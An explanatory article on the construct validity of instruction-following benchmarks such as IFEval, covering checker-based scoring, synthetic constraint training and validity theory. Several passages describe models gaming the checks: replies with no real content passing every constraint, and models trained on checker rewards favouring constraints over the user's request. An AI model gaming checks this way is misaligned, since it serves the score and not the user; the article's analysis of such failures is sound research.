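# Construct validity of instruction-following benchmarks under targeted synthetic training

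## How code scores instruction following, and how models are trained for the tests

Instruction-following benchmarks are sets of test prompts that measure how well a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, does what its users ask. IFEval, the most popular, and the newer IFBench test part of this ability using prompts that each contain at least one verifiable constraint, a requirement that a short program can check, such as a minimum of 400 words or a particular keyword. Developers now generate training data from the same kinds of constraint and use the checking programs to reward models during training, and scores have climbed steeply. A higher score could mean that a model understands its users better, that it is better at following explicit constraints in general, or that it is better only at the constraints in the test. Choosing among these interpretations is a question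 of construct validity, a term from educational and psychological testing for how well the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of some ability.

One IFEval prompt contains a riddle about what a person can catch but not throw, and throw but not catch. The reply must be under 20 words and include a title in double angular brackets. The riddle is the request, meaning the task the user wants done, and the word limit and title are constraints. Suppose a model replies `<<Riddle Answer>> You can catch a cold, and you can throw a party.` This solves the riddle and meets both constraints, since it has a bracketed title and 13 words, counted by hand. But the reply `<<Riddle Answer>> Bananas are yellow.` gets the same full marks, because the checkers, the programs that decide whether a response satisfies each constraint, only count words and search for the brackets.

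### What is in IFEval

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark from Google with 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint in nine groups.

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable format | 6 | a set number of bullet points |
| Keywords | 4 | a word the response must avoid |
| Length | 4 | at most N sentences |
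| Change of case | 3 | capital letters only |
| Detectable content | 2 | a postscript |
| Combination | 2 | two responses with asterisks between them |
| Start and end | 2 | an exact closing phrase |
| Language | 1 | the whole response in Kannada |
| Punctuation | 1 | no commas |

*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that 305 of the prompts have one constraint, 179 have two and 57 have three. That makes 834 constraints in all.

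Each constraint type is a template with blanks that a test item fills in. *IndicIFEval* (2026), which extends the format to 14 Indian languages, lists the fields of an original IFEval item: an ID number, the prompt, the names of the constraint types that apply, and their parameters, such as the required word or the number of sentences. A checker uses only the parameters and the response being scored, so the item includes no correct answer or reference response.

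Zhou and colleagues appended one to three random constraints to each base prompt. Some combinations would have been contradictory, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, so they had a language model flag the illogical ones for removal. They then had a model rephrase the remaining prompts, because with repetitive wording a model might do well only because it had been trained on the phrase. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

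Zhou and colleagues argue for code by pointing to the weaknesses of the other two kinds of judge. Human raters are slow and expensive, and a second panel may not reproduce the first panel's verdicts. A language model is cheap but can make errors that affect the score. Both also have to judge instructions that have no clear standard, such as a request for a funny tone. A program that counts words has none of these problems, and anyone can rerun it. However, a benchmark scored by code can include only instructions that a program can check. Zhou and colleagues picked their 25 types because they thought them easy to verify or common in real use, but being easy to verify is not evidence that users care about an instruction.

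### Four scores from one set of responses

Even simple checks can fail in edge cases. If a prompt demands that an email end with a certain sentence, and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text prevent an exact match. IFEval therefore has two standards. The strict standard runs the checker on the unchanged response. The loose standard runs it on the original and on the seven versions made by deleting the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. A constraint meets the loose standard if any of the eight versions passes.

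There are also two ways to count. Write $s_{ij}=1$ if the response to prompt $i$ satisfies its $j$-th constraint and $s_{ij}=0$ if it does not, with $n_i$ constraints on prompt $i$ and $N$ prompts:

$$\text{prompt level}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i}s_{ij}\qquad\qquad \text{instruction level}=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}s_{ij}}{\sum_{i}n_i}$$

At prompt level a single failure sinks the whole prompt. At instruction level (here "instruction" means a single constraint) every pass counts.

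Now suppose the model answers the riddle correctly but puts a line in front: "Sure! Here is the answer to your riddle, with a title as you asked:". Those 14 extra words bring the total to 27, and the response fails the word limit. Without its first line it passes. Put this response among three invented ones:

| Prompt | Constraints | Strict passes | Loose passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
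| B (the riddle) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Strict accuracy is 2 of 4 at prompt level (50%) and 5 of 7 at instruction level (71%). Loose accuracy is 3 of 4 (75%) and 6 of 7 (86%). The riddle's pass under loose scoring is debatable, since the prompt set the limit for the entire reply and the user received 27 words. Zhou and colleagues warn of such false passes and offer the loose score only as a complement to the strict one.

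When tested in November 2023, GPT-4 passed 416 of the 541 prompts (76.89%) and 697 of the 834 constraints (83.57%) on the strict standard. The loose standard added 13 prompts and 15 constraints, raising the scores to 79.30% and 85.37%. The choice of score matters more for a weaker model. The same set of responses from PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, scored from 43.07% to 59.11% depending on which score was used.

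Developers do not all report the same score. NVIDIA gave both strict scores for its Nemotron-4 340B model, while the Allen Institute for AI gave the loose prompt-level score for its Tülu 3 models. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four scores. A difference of a few points between two publications may therefore come only from the choice of score.

### Training data from the test's own constraint types

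Developers can also use a list of constraint templates with working checkers to generate training data. They can take any request, choose a constraint type, fill in its blanks and add the constraint to the request, producing a prompt much like a test item. Targeted synthetic training is training on machine-generated prompts built to resemble what a benchmark tests. Developers use such prompts in three main ways, two of which rely on responses collected in advance.

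Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate a reference response. For a prompt $q$ and a reference response $y^*$ made up of tokens (words or pieces of words), training lowers the loss that *SciIF* (2026), a study of instruction following in science, writes as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid q,\, y^*_{<t}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the next token of the reference. If all the references satisfy their constraints, the model learns to produce text that satisfies its constraints too.

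Preference training uses two responses to the same prompt $x$, a chosen one $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$. The common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability, relative to the starting model, over the rejected one. With verifiable constraints nobody has to judge which response is better. A response that passes its checks can serve as the chosen one and a response that fails as the rejected one.

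In 2024, NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B on prompts built from IFEval's templates. Its team used hand-written patterns to combine synthetic requests, such as "Write an essay about machine learning", with constraints drawn at random from those templates. Some prompts applied the constraint to every later turn of a conversation, and others asked the model to revise its previous response to fit a constraint. A Python program chose the preferred responses for the preference data. The model's strict prompt-level score on IFEval was 46.4 after a first stage of fine-tuning on code alone, 61.4 after general fine-tuning, and 61.7 after DPO. It rose to 78.2 after one round of a related preference method that also factors in how much better the chosen response is, and ended at 79.9.

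That 33.5-point increase may reflect other changes in training as well as the constraint data. The general fine-tuning stage mixed 200,000 examples from many tasks, and the largest increase coincided with both a new training method and 300,000 new preference examples. Measuring the contribution of the constraint prompts would require a second run that was identical except for leaving them out.

The Allen Institute for AI came closer to such a comparison with Tülu 3, a family of open models that it also released in 2024. Its team wrote 33 seed instructions by hand, one or two for each of IFEval's 25 types. The team then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o one seed at a time with a persona, a one-line description of a person such as a machine learning researcher, and asked for a new instruction that this person might write. The personas came from a pool of about 250,000 and kept the prompts varied. GPT-4o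 also wrote the responses. The resulting Tülu 3 persona set for instruction following has 29,980 prompts with responses, all on IFEval's types. When the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model without any persona data, its IFEval score after supervised fine-tuning was 53.6 instead of 72.8. That run also left out the persona sets for mathematics and code, so it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the instruction-following set, but leaving those out is unlikely to have caused a 19-point loss on word limits and keywords.

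The same team searched its training data for eight-token sequences shared with test prompts and removed training sets, or single examples, that overlapped too much with a test. This search finds copied prompts but does not flag a new prompt that asks for at least 250 words where the test asks for at least 300. A training set can therefore contain none of IFEval's prompts and still cover every type of constraint in IFEval.

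Researchers now treat the Tülu 3 persona set and IFEval as an ordinary training set and its test. In *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a way to adjust models after fine-tuning. They train separate models on mathematics, code and the persona set, and test them on a mathematics benchmark, a coding benchmark and IFEval, respectively.

### Checkers as the reward

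In reinforcement learning, the third way to use such prompts, the model writes its own responses during training and a reward tells good from bad. The usual algorithm here is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ responses, each response gets a reward $R_k$, and the algorithm compares every reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_k=\frac{R_k-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

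Training makes responses with a positive $A_k$ more likely and those with a negative $A_k$ less likely. If four responses earn rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1, their $A_k$ values are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all four earn the same reward, every $A_k$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, turned this into a recipe that they call IF-RLVR, for instruction following by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It runs as follows:

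1. Sample a prompt from a public fine-tuning dataset.
2. Append between one and six constraints, and consult a list of known conflicts so that no two contradict each other.
3. Let the model write a group of responses (16 per prompt in the standard setup).
4. Run the checker for each constraint on each response, and add up the results as the reward.
5. Update the model with GRPO.

For a prompt with $n$ constraints, the reward of one response is

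$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, m_i\, w_i$$

where $v_i$ is the checker's verdict on constraint $i$, and the multiplier $m_i$ and weight $w_i$ allow some constraints to count for more than others. With both set to 1 and a verdict of 1 for each pass, a response that satisfies four of five constraints earns 4. Partial success therefore pays, unlike in IFEval's prompt-level score. The sum has no term for the request, and Pyatkin and colleagues found that models trained this way tend to put the constraints first.

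The training constraints come from IFEval's own list, with wider ranges for the numbers in the blanks, and from IFTrain, a set of 29 constraints with checkers that the team wrote by hand to exercise basic skills such as copying and counting. Some IFTrain constraints closely resemble IFEval's types, such as writing two paragraphs with a divider between them. Others are stranger, such as starting every sentence with a given word, enclosing every word in square brackets, or using no word twice. The same team built IFBench, a separate set of 58 constraint types, to test models on constraints outside the training set. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, and a run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

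An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already gone through DPO rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval under this recipe. The team also compared training methods, using the same starting model, prompts, constraints and checkers for each. Further DPO gave a strict IFEval score of 79.67, and GRPO gave 89.65. Part of the reason may be how the preference pairs were made. A chosen response had to satisfy every constraint, and the five models that supplied the responses did this on only 6% to 26% of the prompts. Of the fully correct cases, 54% had a single constraint and 2% had five, so the pairs came mostly from easy prompts. GRPO can also learn from a hard prompt, as long as some attempts pass more checks than others.

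### Practice in 2026

Reinforcement learning against checkers is now a regular part of training pipelines. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a later model, describes it as the first of several reinforcement learning stages and reports a score of 83.13% on IFBench. The NVIDIA team put this stage first because they found that it can lower scores on tests of human preference. Later training on preferences can recover those scores while barely affecting instruction-following scores. The team also found that long runs led models to use far more tokens than the constraints required.

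*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe from September, trains instruction following on 14,000 synthetic single-turn prompts, each with several constraints that Python code can check, such as length limits and keywords. A second synthetic dataset trains the model to keep to instructions over a long conversation. The recipe's developers evaluate this stage on IFEval, IFBench and AdvancedIF, a benchmark with expert-written criteria. Some test makers now supply training material too. *LIFT* (2026), for example, presents a new benchmark together with a training set and the code that synthesizes it.

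AI agents can now assemble training data for a specific test without a person's help. *ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that takes a model and a benchmark, then repeatedly finds where the model fails, searches the research literature for remedies, assembles training data and trains the model. On IFEval, the system started with Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a small open model that satisfied all constraints on 66.66% of the test prompts. It first trained the model on the Tülu 3 persona set, then added a second public dataset, and raised the score to 74.50% within 24 hours.

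In a longer, 100-hour run, the system began to write its own training examples. It targeted weaknesses found in its error analysis, such as keyword counts and capitalization, and kept only answers that passed IFEval's official checks. The first attempt replaced most of the broader training mixture with these examples and lowered the score. The system then went back to the earlier model and added the examples to the full mixture instead. The seventh version, trained on answers that spell out how they meet each constraint, reached 85.18%, or 391 of 459 test prompts. The eighth, which focused more narrowly on exact counts, fell to 83.00%. Because 85.18% is the best of eight versions from a single run, a repeat might well peak somewhat lower.

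These scores come from 459 IFEval prompts that the agents never saw. The agents worked from the benchmark's other 82 prompts, which rules out the possibility that the model had memorized the test. But both groups of prompts use the same 25 types of constraint, as did the official checks that filtered the training data. Yao and colleagues note that those checks confirm that an answer meets the constraints, not that it is factually correct.

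## What construct validity means for an instruction-following score

The best model that Yao and colleagues' agents trained passed every check on 391 of 459 IFEval prompts. To call that model good at following instructions is to interpret the count, and a reader could mean at least three things by it:

1. The model satisfies IFEval's 25 types of constraint, on new prompts as well as on those in the test.
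2. The model satisfies explicit, checkable constraints in general, including types that IFEval leaves out.
3. The model grasps what users want and acts on it.

Claim (2) includes claim (1), since IFEval's 25 instruction types are among the constraints that a program can check. Claim (3) is different because it concerns what users want. Much of that is beyond what a short program can check, such as whether a cover letter suits the job, and users often don't state it. The same score can be good evidence for claim (1) and poor evidence for claim (3), so whether IFEval is valid depends on the claim.

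### Constructs and the evidence for them

Psychologists faced this difficulty with qualities such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. Some tests avoid it. An employer who uses a block-handling test to predict job performance doesn't need to know what the test measures, as long as its predictions are accurate. A teacher can find out whether pupils can spell the 500 words on a list by testing them on a sample. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses the remaining cases, where neither an outcome nor a set of tasks fully defines the quality of interest. It calls such a quality a construct, which is an attribute that the tester supposes people have and assumes their test performance reflects.

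Claim (1) is much like the spelling list, because anyone can fill in IFEval's templates again and test the model on the new prompts. Claim (3) has no comparable list, and no single outcome defines it. Even user ratings, the obvious candidate, are an imperfect measure because a user may rate a confident wrong answer highly.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrated the evidence for a construct with an imagined test given to students. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much the students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but show almost no correlation with career aims or social class. A measure of anxiety should produce the first two correlations,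 and the near absence of the others counts against ambition. Psychologists now call these two kinds of evidence convergent and discriminant. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, a construct belongs to a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. An interpretation of a test gains support when predictions from the network come true.

If IFEval scores reflect a grasp of what users want, high-scoring models should also do well on requests with no constraints attached, and users who choose those models should get better help. If a model's IFEval score rose but its user ratings stayed flat, that result alone would not show where the fault lies, because either the score or the ratings could be a poor measure of the construct.

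Evidence of this kind comes in degrees. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a creativity test that correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which is by definition unrelated to creativity, and at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity. The squared correlations are shares of the variation in test scores. At least 16% is irrelevant to creativity and, tentatively, at least 36% reflects it, so creativity accounts for between 36% and 84%.

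They also recommended examining the scoring procedure itself, which can be enough to rule out an interpretation. Their example was a family of "empathy" tests, in which a judge briefly observes people and predicts their answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis had shown that the scores depended on how the judge sees people in general, so they could not count as evidence that the judge had read a particular person well. IFEval is even easier to analyse. Its scores are calculated only from the checkers' results, and no checker tests whether the response answers the request. One checker compares the response with the request, for a constraint to repeat the request before answering it, but it tests only whether the request was repeated. The reply about bananas therefore has to score as well as the solved riddle, which can be known without running a model.

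They also treated the effects of coaching as evidence about a test's validity. If coaching improves a pupil's intellectual work in school as well as the test score, the test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning. If coaching raises only the score, the test is a poor measure of that construct. Targeted synthetic training is coaching in this sense, so judging IFEval's validity requires measuring what else improves when the score does.

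Cronbach and Meehl's conclusion was that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

### Two ways for a score to mislead

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, built this conclusion into a unified theory of validity in 1989. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, defines validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores and the actions based on it. He names two main threats to validity. The first is construct underrepresentation, in which the test misses important parts of the construct. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something other than the construct affects the scores. For example, poor readers may fail a history test because its prose is difficult, and a musician may score too high on a sight-reading test because they happen to have rehearsed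 the piece.

How much each threat matters depends on the claim. Leaving the request unscored is not a defect for claim (1), which doesn't mention answering it, but for claim (3) it omits a central part of the construct. A model that has trained on thousands of prompts with IFEval's constraint types really is better at those types, which is the skill claim (1) describes. Such practice is a problem for claim (2), because the model's score may be higher than its performance on an unfamiliar constraint would be.

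Messick warns that people will dispute what counts as irrelevant to a construct. For example, skill at communicating mathematical ideas could distort a test of mathematical knowledge, yet American curriculum standards made it part of a broader ability called "mathematical power". Word counting similarly has little to do with understanding people, but a user filling in a box with a 100-word limit needs an answer that fits.

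He also treats the consequences of using a test as part of its validity. A bad consequence does not make a test invalid by itself, but it counts against the test when one of the two threats causes it. Pyatkin and colleagues found that models trained on checkers tend to put the constraints ahead of the request. This looks like such a case, since the models' reward had no term for the request.

### From score to claim in Kane's steps

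The measurement theorist Michael Kane recast validation as evaluating an argument. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) has testers state the claims they base on the scores and then judge how plausible those claims are. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to his framework, describes four inferences. Scoring turns an observation into a score. Generalisation takes the score to reflect performance across the test setting, and extrapolation takes it to reflect performance in the real world. The last inference, implications, applies the score to a decision.

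The argument from an IFEval score to claim (3) then runs as follows, with extrapolation split in two because it passes through claim (2):

| Step | What one infers | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The response met its constraints | Checkers agree with careful human readers | Correct responses fail because of bold text or other trivia |
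| Generalisation | The model does as well on other prompts with the same 25 types: claim (1) | Similar scores on freshly written prompts | A drop when the wording, numbers or keywords change |
| Extrapolation to other constraints | The model does as well on other checkable constraints: claim (2) | Similar results on types outside the test | High scores on the 25 types and low scores on new ones |
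| Extrapolation to users' wants | The model acts on what users want: claim (3) | High-scoring models also serve users better in real conversations | Responses that pass the checks but ignore the request |
| Use | The score is a sound basis for choosing or training a model | Users are better off with models chosen or trained this way | Training for the score makes answers worse |

Scoring is the strongest step, since anyone can read and rerun the code. For generalisation, the number of prompts matters. GPT-4's strict score of 76.89% on 541 prompts has a standard error of

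$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7689\times 0.2311}{541}}\approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 percentage points. If the prompts were a random sample of all that the templates could produce, the 95% interval would extend about 3.6 points either way. That is precise enough for claim (1), though not for ranking two models a point apart.

More prompts of the same kind would not help with claim (2), which depends on the number and choice of constraint types. IFEval has 25 types, which Zhou and colleagues picked by judgement. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), from the exam board Cambridge Assessment, uses a syllabus to explain Kane's "universe of generalisation". This is the range of tasks that an exam might reasonably have included, given its syllabus, and a wider domain of competence lies beyond it. IFEval's only syllabus is its list of types, so the test's internal statistics provide no evidence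 about claims that go beyond that list.

The inference to what users want is weaker still. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the same framework, lists an authentic test context as one kind of evidence for extrapolation. Zhou and colleagues attached IFEval's constraints to its base prompts at random, so a prompt may not resemble anything a user would ask for. The guide to Kane's framework recommends first collecting evidence on the most questionable assumption, which here is that passing the checks reflects serving users. Better checkers or a longer test would strengthen other steps in the argument, which are already fairly strong.

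### Two imagined cases

Suppose a model scores 100% on IFEval by writing text that passes every check but has no content. Asked for a 400-word letter to a landlord with no commas, it writes 400 words of filler without commas. Claim (1) is true of this model, and claim (3) is false. Claim (2) might be true, and testing the model on new constraint types would show whether it is.

Now suppose an assistant understands every request and answers it well but cannot count words. If a third of the test prompts have a length limit, and the assistant misses half of those limits but makes no other mistakes, its prompt-level score is 83%. That is 17 points below the filler model's score, although nearly every user would prefer the assistant.

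The filler model's high score comes from underrepresentation, because the test doesn't check whether the reply contains the letter. The assistant's lower score is harder to classify. If a user asks for at least 400 words because that seems a reasonable length, a good letter of 385 words meets the user's need, but the checker fails it. If an application form cuts off everything after 100 words, a reply of 115 words fails the user too. Inability to count words is therefore partly a real shortcoming under claim (3), but IFEval gives it too much weight, since it fails the whole prompt for a missed word limit and deducts nothing for a missing answer.

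No real model is likely to match either description exactly. Among models without special training on constraints, the two abilities may well rise together, because a more capable model is better at both. An IFEval score could then be a fair indicator of claim (3) without measuring it directly. Training against the checkers can improve one ability without the other, which breaks that connection. Evidence of validity from 2023 may therefore not hold for a model trained in 2026. Messick calls validity an evolving property for this sort of reason.

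### Validity as a matter of cause

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They reject the emphasis on interpretation. On their account, a thermometer is valid because heat makes the mercury expand, regardless of what anyone concludes from its readings. Validation research should therefore study how the attribute affects the scores, rather than how it relates to other attributes.

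If they are right, the first question is whether the skill IFEval is meant to measure exists. Avoiding commas, counting sentences and writing in Kannada may depend on separate mechanisms in a model. In that case, claim (1) would still hold as a summary of behaviour averaged over the 25 types, but the "general skill at constraints" in claim (2) might not exist.

The standard of evidence would also change. A correlation between IFEval scores and user ratings across many models would not establish validity, because a third factor, such as model size, could raise both. Researchers would have to trace the mechanism or intervene, for example by improving a model's understanding of requests without changing how it handles constraints, then checking whether its IFEval score rises.

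However, even a test that is valid in this sense can produce a misleading gain. The definition requires the attribute to affect the scores but doesn't exclude other causes. A working thermometer's reading also rises when someone holds a match to the bulb. Even if IFEval scores depend on how well models understand users, a particular model's whole gain could come from practice with word limits. Researchers would have to find the cause of that gain separately.

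For targeted training, the two views differ less in practice than in principle. Both favour training a model on constraints and measuring what else changes, and Cronbach and Meehl had already ranked experimental intervention above retesting people after uncontrolled experience. The two views disagree about correlations between benchmarks, which Messick counts as ordinary evidence of validity and Borsboom and colleagues treat only as a hint.

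### How benchmark developers handle validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed how far published language model benchmarks address these questions. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and natural language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a small language model reduced them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each, they recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and the claims its developers made.

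Almost every article had a weakness in at least one of these areas. While 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because agreement between reviewers was moderate. On 46 articles that two people reviewed, the mean kappa was 0.524, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample also excludes benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review.

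People who define a construct differently can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one person uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault, and another also includes repressed hostility. The same study then convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. "Instruction following" can be misunderstood in the same way because the phrase fits all three claims.

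Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the phenomenon, measure nothing else, sample tasks representatively, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. Under the second, they note that 21.1% of the benchmarks require structured output formats, which are difficult for some models for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. They suggest measuring formatting skill separately. The ability that IFEval measures is therefore a source of construct-irrelevant variance in a reasoning benchmark, and training on format constraints could raise a model's reasoning score without improving its reasoning.

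Bean and colleagues' advice on contamination covers more than leaked test items. When a benchmark becomes popular, researchers keep the methods that do well on it, and over time those methods come to suit that particular test. They compare this to tuning a model repeatedly on the same validation set. A search for copied prompts, like the one the Tülu 3 team ran, cannot detect this gradual fitting.

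They demonstrate the recommendations on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They conclude that it is generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics, although contamination has probably contributed to rising scores, and that its developers should be clearer when they extend the interpretation of scores to logical reasoning. A similar conclusion could apply to IFEval, with claim (1) in place of school mathematics and claim (3) in place of reasoning.

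### Whether concepts made for people fit language models

All these theories were developed for human test-takers. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues that researchers too easily assume that tests designed for people measure the same thing in language models. In one experiment he reviews, changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. In another, models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. Lin uses the term "measurement phantom" for a statistical pattern that researchers mistake for a real psychological phenomenon. Applying Borsboom and colleagues' criterion, he argues that when a model endorses the sentence "I worry about the future", the score measures anxiety only if the model has anxiety that causes the answer.

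Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, raise a similar doubt about ability tests. Medical licensing exams work as a proxy for readiness to practise because examiners have refined them over decades of observing human candidates, but the same questions may not be a proxy for a model's readiness.

The simplest form of this objection doesn't apply to IFEval, because it was designed for language models and scores what a model produces rather than what the model reports about itself. But people may still interpret the score using an assumption from human testing. A person who writes a 400-word letter to a landlord without using a comma has almost certainly understood that somebody wanted a letter, so an examiner could score only the word count and the commas and still learn something about comprehension. The examiner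 can't rely on this inference when a model has trained against the checkers.

One reply is to use "construct" in a weaker sense. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use it for a systematic pattern in a model's responses, without claiming anything about an inner state. On this reading, a model "grasps" what users want if it reliably acts on their wants across many kinds of request, and claim (3) needs no theory of machine understanding. Borsboom and colleagues would presumably object that a pattern in responses cannot also cause those responses. Lin takes a position between these two, recommending "computational analogs" that keep a construct's role in a theory but allow for the fact that computers work differently. For instruction following, such an analogue might be whatever process in the model makes the content of its response depend on the content of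 the request. Researchers could look for that process without assuming it resembles human comprehension.

Alaa and colleagues propose using hospital records to check whether a model's score on exam questions predicts its accuracy on similar real patients. Their first experiments with clinical data found significant gaps in the validity of popular medical benchmarks. The equivalent for IFEval would compare models' scores with how well they serve people in ordinary use. Hospital records contain diagnoses to check a model against, but there is usually no record of whether a chatbot user got what they wanted.

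## Which user instructions the benchmarks cover and which they leave out

A high IFEval score would be stronger evidence for claim (3), that a model grasps what users want, if IFEval's constraints were a fair sample of what users ask for. Educational testers use the term "content validity" for how well a test's items represent the whole domain of interest. For instruction following, it depends on what users ask for and how much of that a short program can check.

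### What users ask for

Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built *WILDIFEVAL* from about a million conversations on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people try out and compare chatbots. They took the opening message of each conversation and dropped any that were toxic, about code or not in English. They then used a language model to classify whether each remaining message was a task with constraints, and kept the 10% it classified with the most confidence. A second model split each task into separate constraints. When they checked 100 of these splits by hand, the mean ratings for correctness, completeness and independence were all above 4.6 out of 5.

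The first version of WildIFEval has 11,813 tasks and 29,874 distinct constraints. It averages 3.25 constraints per task, compared with 1.54 in IFEval. The current version has 7,523 tasks and 24,731 distinct constraints. Lior and colleagues used a language model to sort the constraints into eight categories. The examples below come from real tasks, except the one for Ensure Quality, which comes from the category's definition.

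| Category | Example | Nearest IFEval types |
|---|---|---|
| Include / Avoid | mention the puppy's black spots | required and forbidden words |
| Focus / Emphasis | consider that low confidence may come from character, not schooling | none |
| Style and Tone | make the advice professional and encouraging | none |
| Persona and Role | act as a yoga coach | none |
| Format and Structure | give each restaurant's name, then its description | titles, sections, bullet points |
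| Length | use no more than 150 words | limits on words or sentences |
| Ensure Quality | make sure the answer is not biased | none |
| Editing | change 75% of the words | none |

Include / Avoid and Focus / Emphasis are the most common categories, and Editing is the rarest. By a rough sorting, 24 of IFEval's 25 instruction types belong under Include / Avoid, Format and Structure, or Length. The other type, a response in a particular language, doesn't fit any category well. IFEval only partly covers these three categories. Its keyword checkers can find the word "spots" in a poem, but a user who asks for a poem that mentions a puppy's spots wants them described, which the poem may do without using that word.

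WildIFEval is also an imperfect sample. Some visitors to Chatbot Arena come to test the models, and Lior and colleagues found that some of the tasks with many constraints were attempts to trick a model into saying things it shouldn't. They also selected the clearest cases of tasks with constraints, so their data can't show how many requests have no constraints.

They also don't report what share of the constraints code could check. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) gives a figure for a narrower setting, in which models develop proposals over several turns. Of 234 hard constraints, 104 (44.4%) contain a number that a program can test against the proposal, such as a cap on a budget or a duration. The share for emails and poems could be lower, since they involve fewer budgets, or higher, since this count leaves out checkable constraints without numbers, such as keywords.

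Programs can check some of what users ask for, such as the lengths of a 16-line poem and a 150-word literature review requested in WildIFEval. Surge AI (2025), a company that sells training data, therefore exaggerates when it argues that there is "almost no overlap" between the instructions people give and those that Python can verify.

How much the mismatch matters depends on the model. Let $a_c$ be the model's success rate on constraints of category $c$, $w_c$ the share of the test's constraints in that category, and $p_c$ the share of users' constraints in it. The test's average then differs from the average over users' constraints by

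$$\sum_c w_c a_c-\sum_c p_c a_c=\sum_c (w_c-p_c)\,a_c$$

If the model does equally well in every category, the mismatch between the benchmark's constraints and users' constraints doesn't bias the score. Suppose instead that the model satisfies 95% of the constraints that code can check and 70% of the rest, and that code can check 40% of users' constraints (all invented numbers). A benchmark with only checkable constraints would give a score of 95%, but the model would satisfy only 80% of users' constraints.

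A test full of length limits could also understate how well a model follows users' constraints. Lior and colleagues found that every model did markedly worse on length than on other categories of constraint.

### What the tests leave out

Besides the obvious omissions of tone, persona and emphasis, the benchmarks leave out instructions about audience. For example, one WildIFEval user wanted a 100-word summary of computer science suitable for a high school student. Code can count the words, but it can't check whether a teenager would follow the explanation.

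Users also leave some requirements unstated. Surge AI gives the example "I'm vegetarian; suggest 3 restaurants". A program can check that the response lists three restaurants, but the user never states the main requirement, that the restaurants serve vegetarian food.

Other instructions apply only under certain conditions. In an example from Surge AI, a customer with a low enough balance gets a refund without review, but a high fraud score blocks it. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark for models that work as agents, has a language model split each such constraint into a yes-or-no question about the condition and a constraint that is checked only if the answer is yes. Instructions for agents are also far longer than IFEval's. According to *SEIF* (2026), those in AgentIF average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints.

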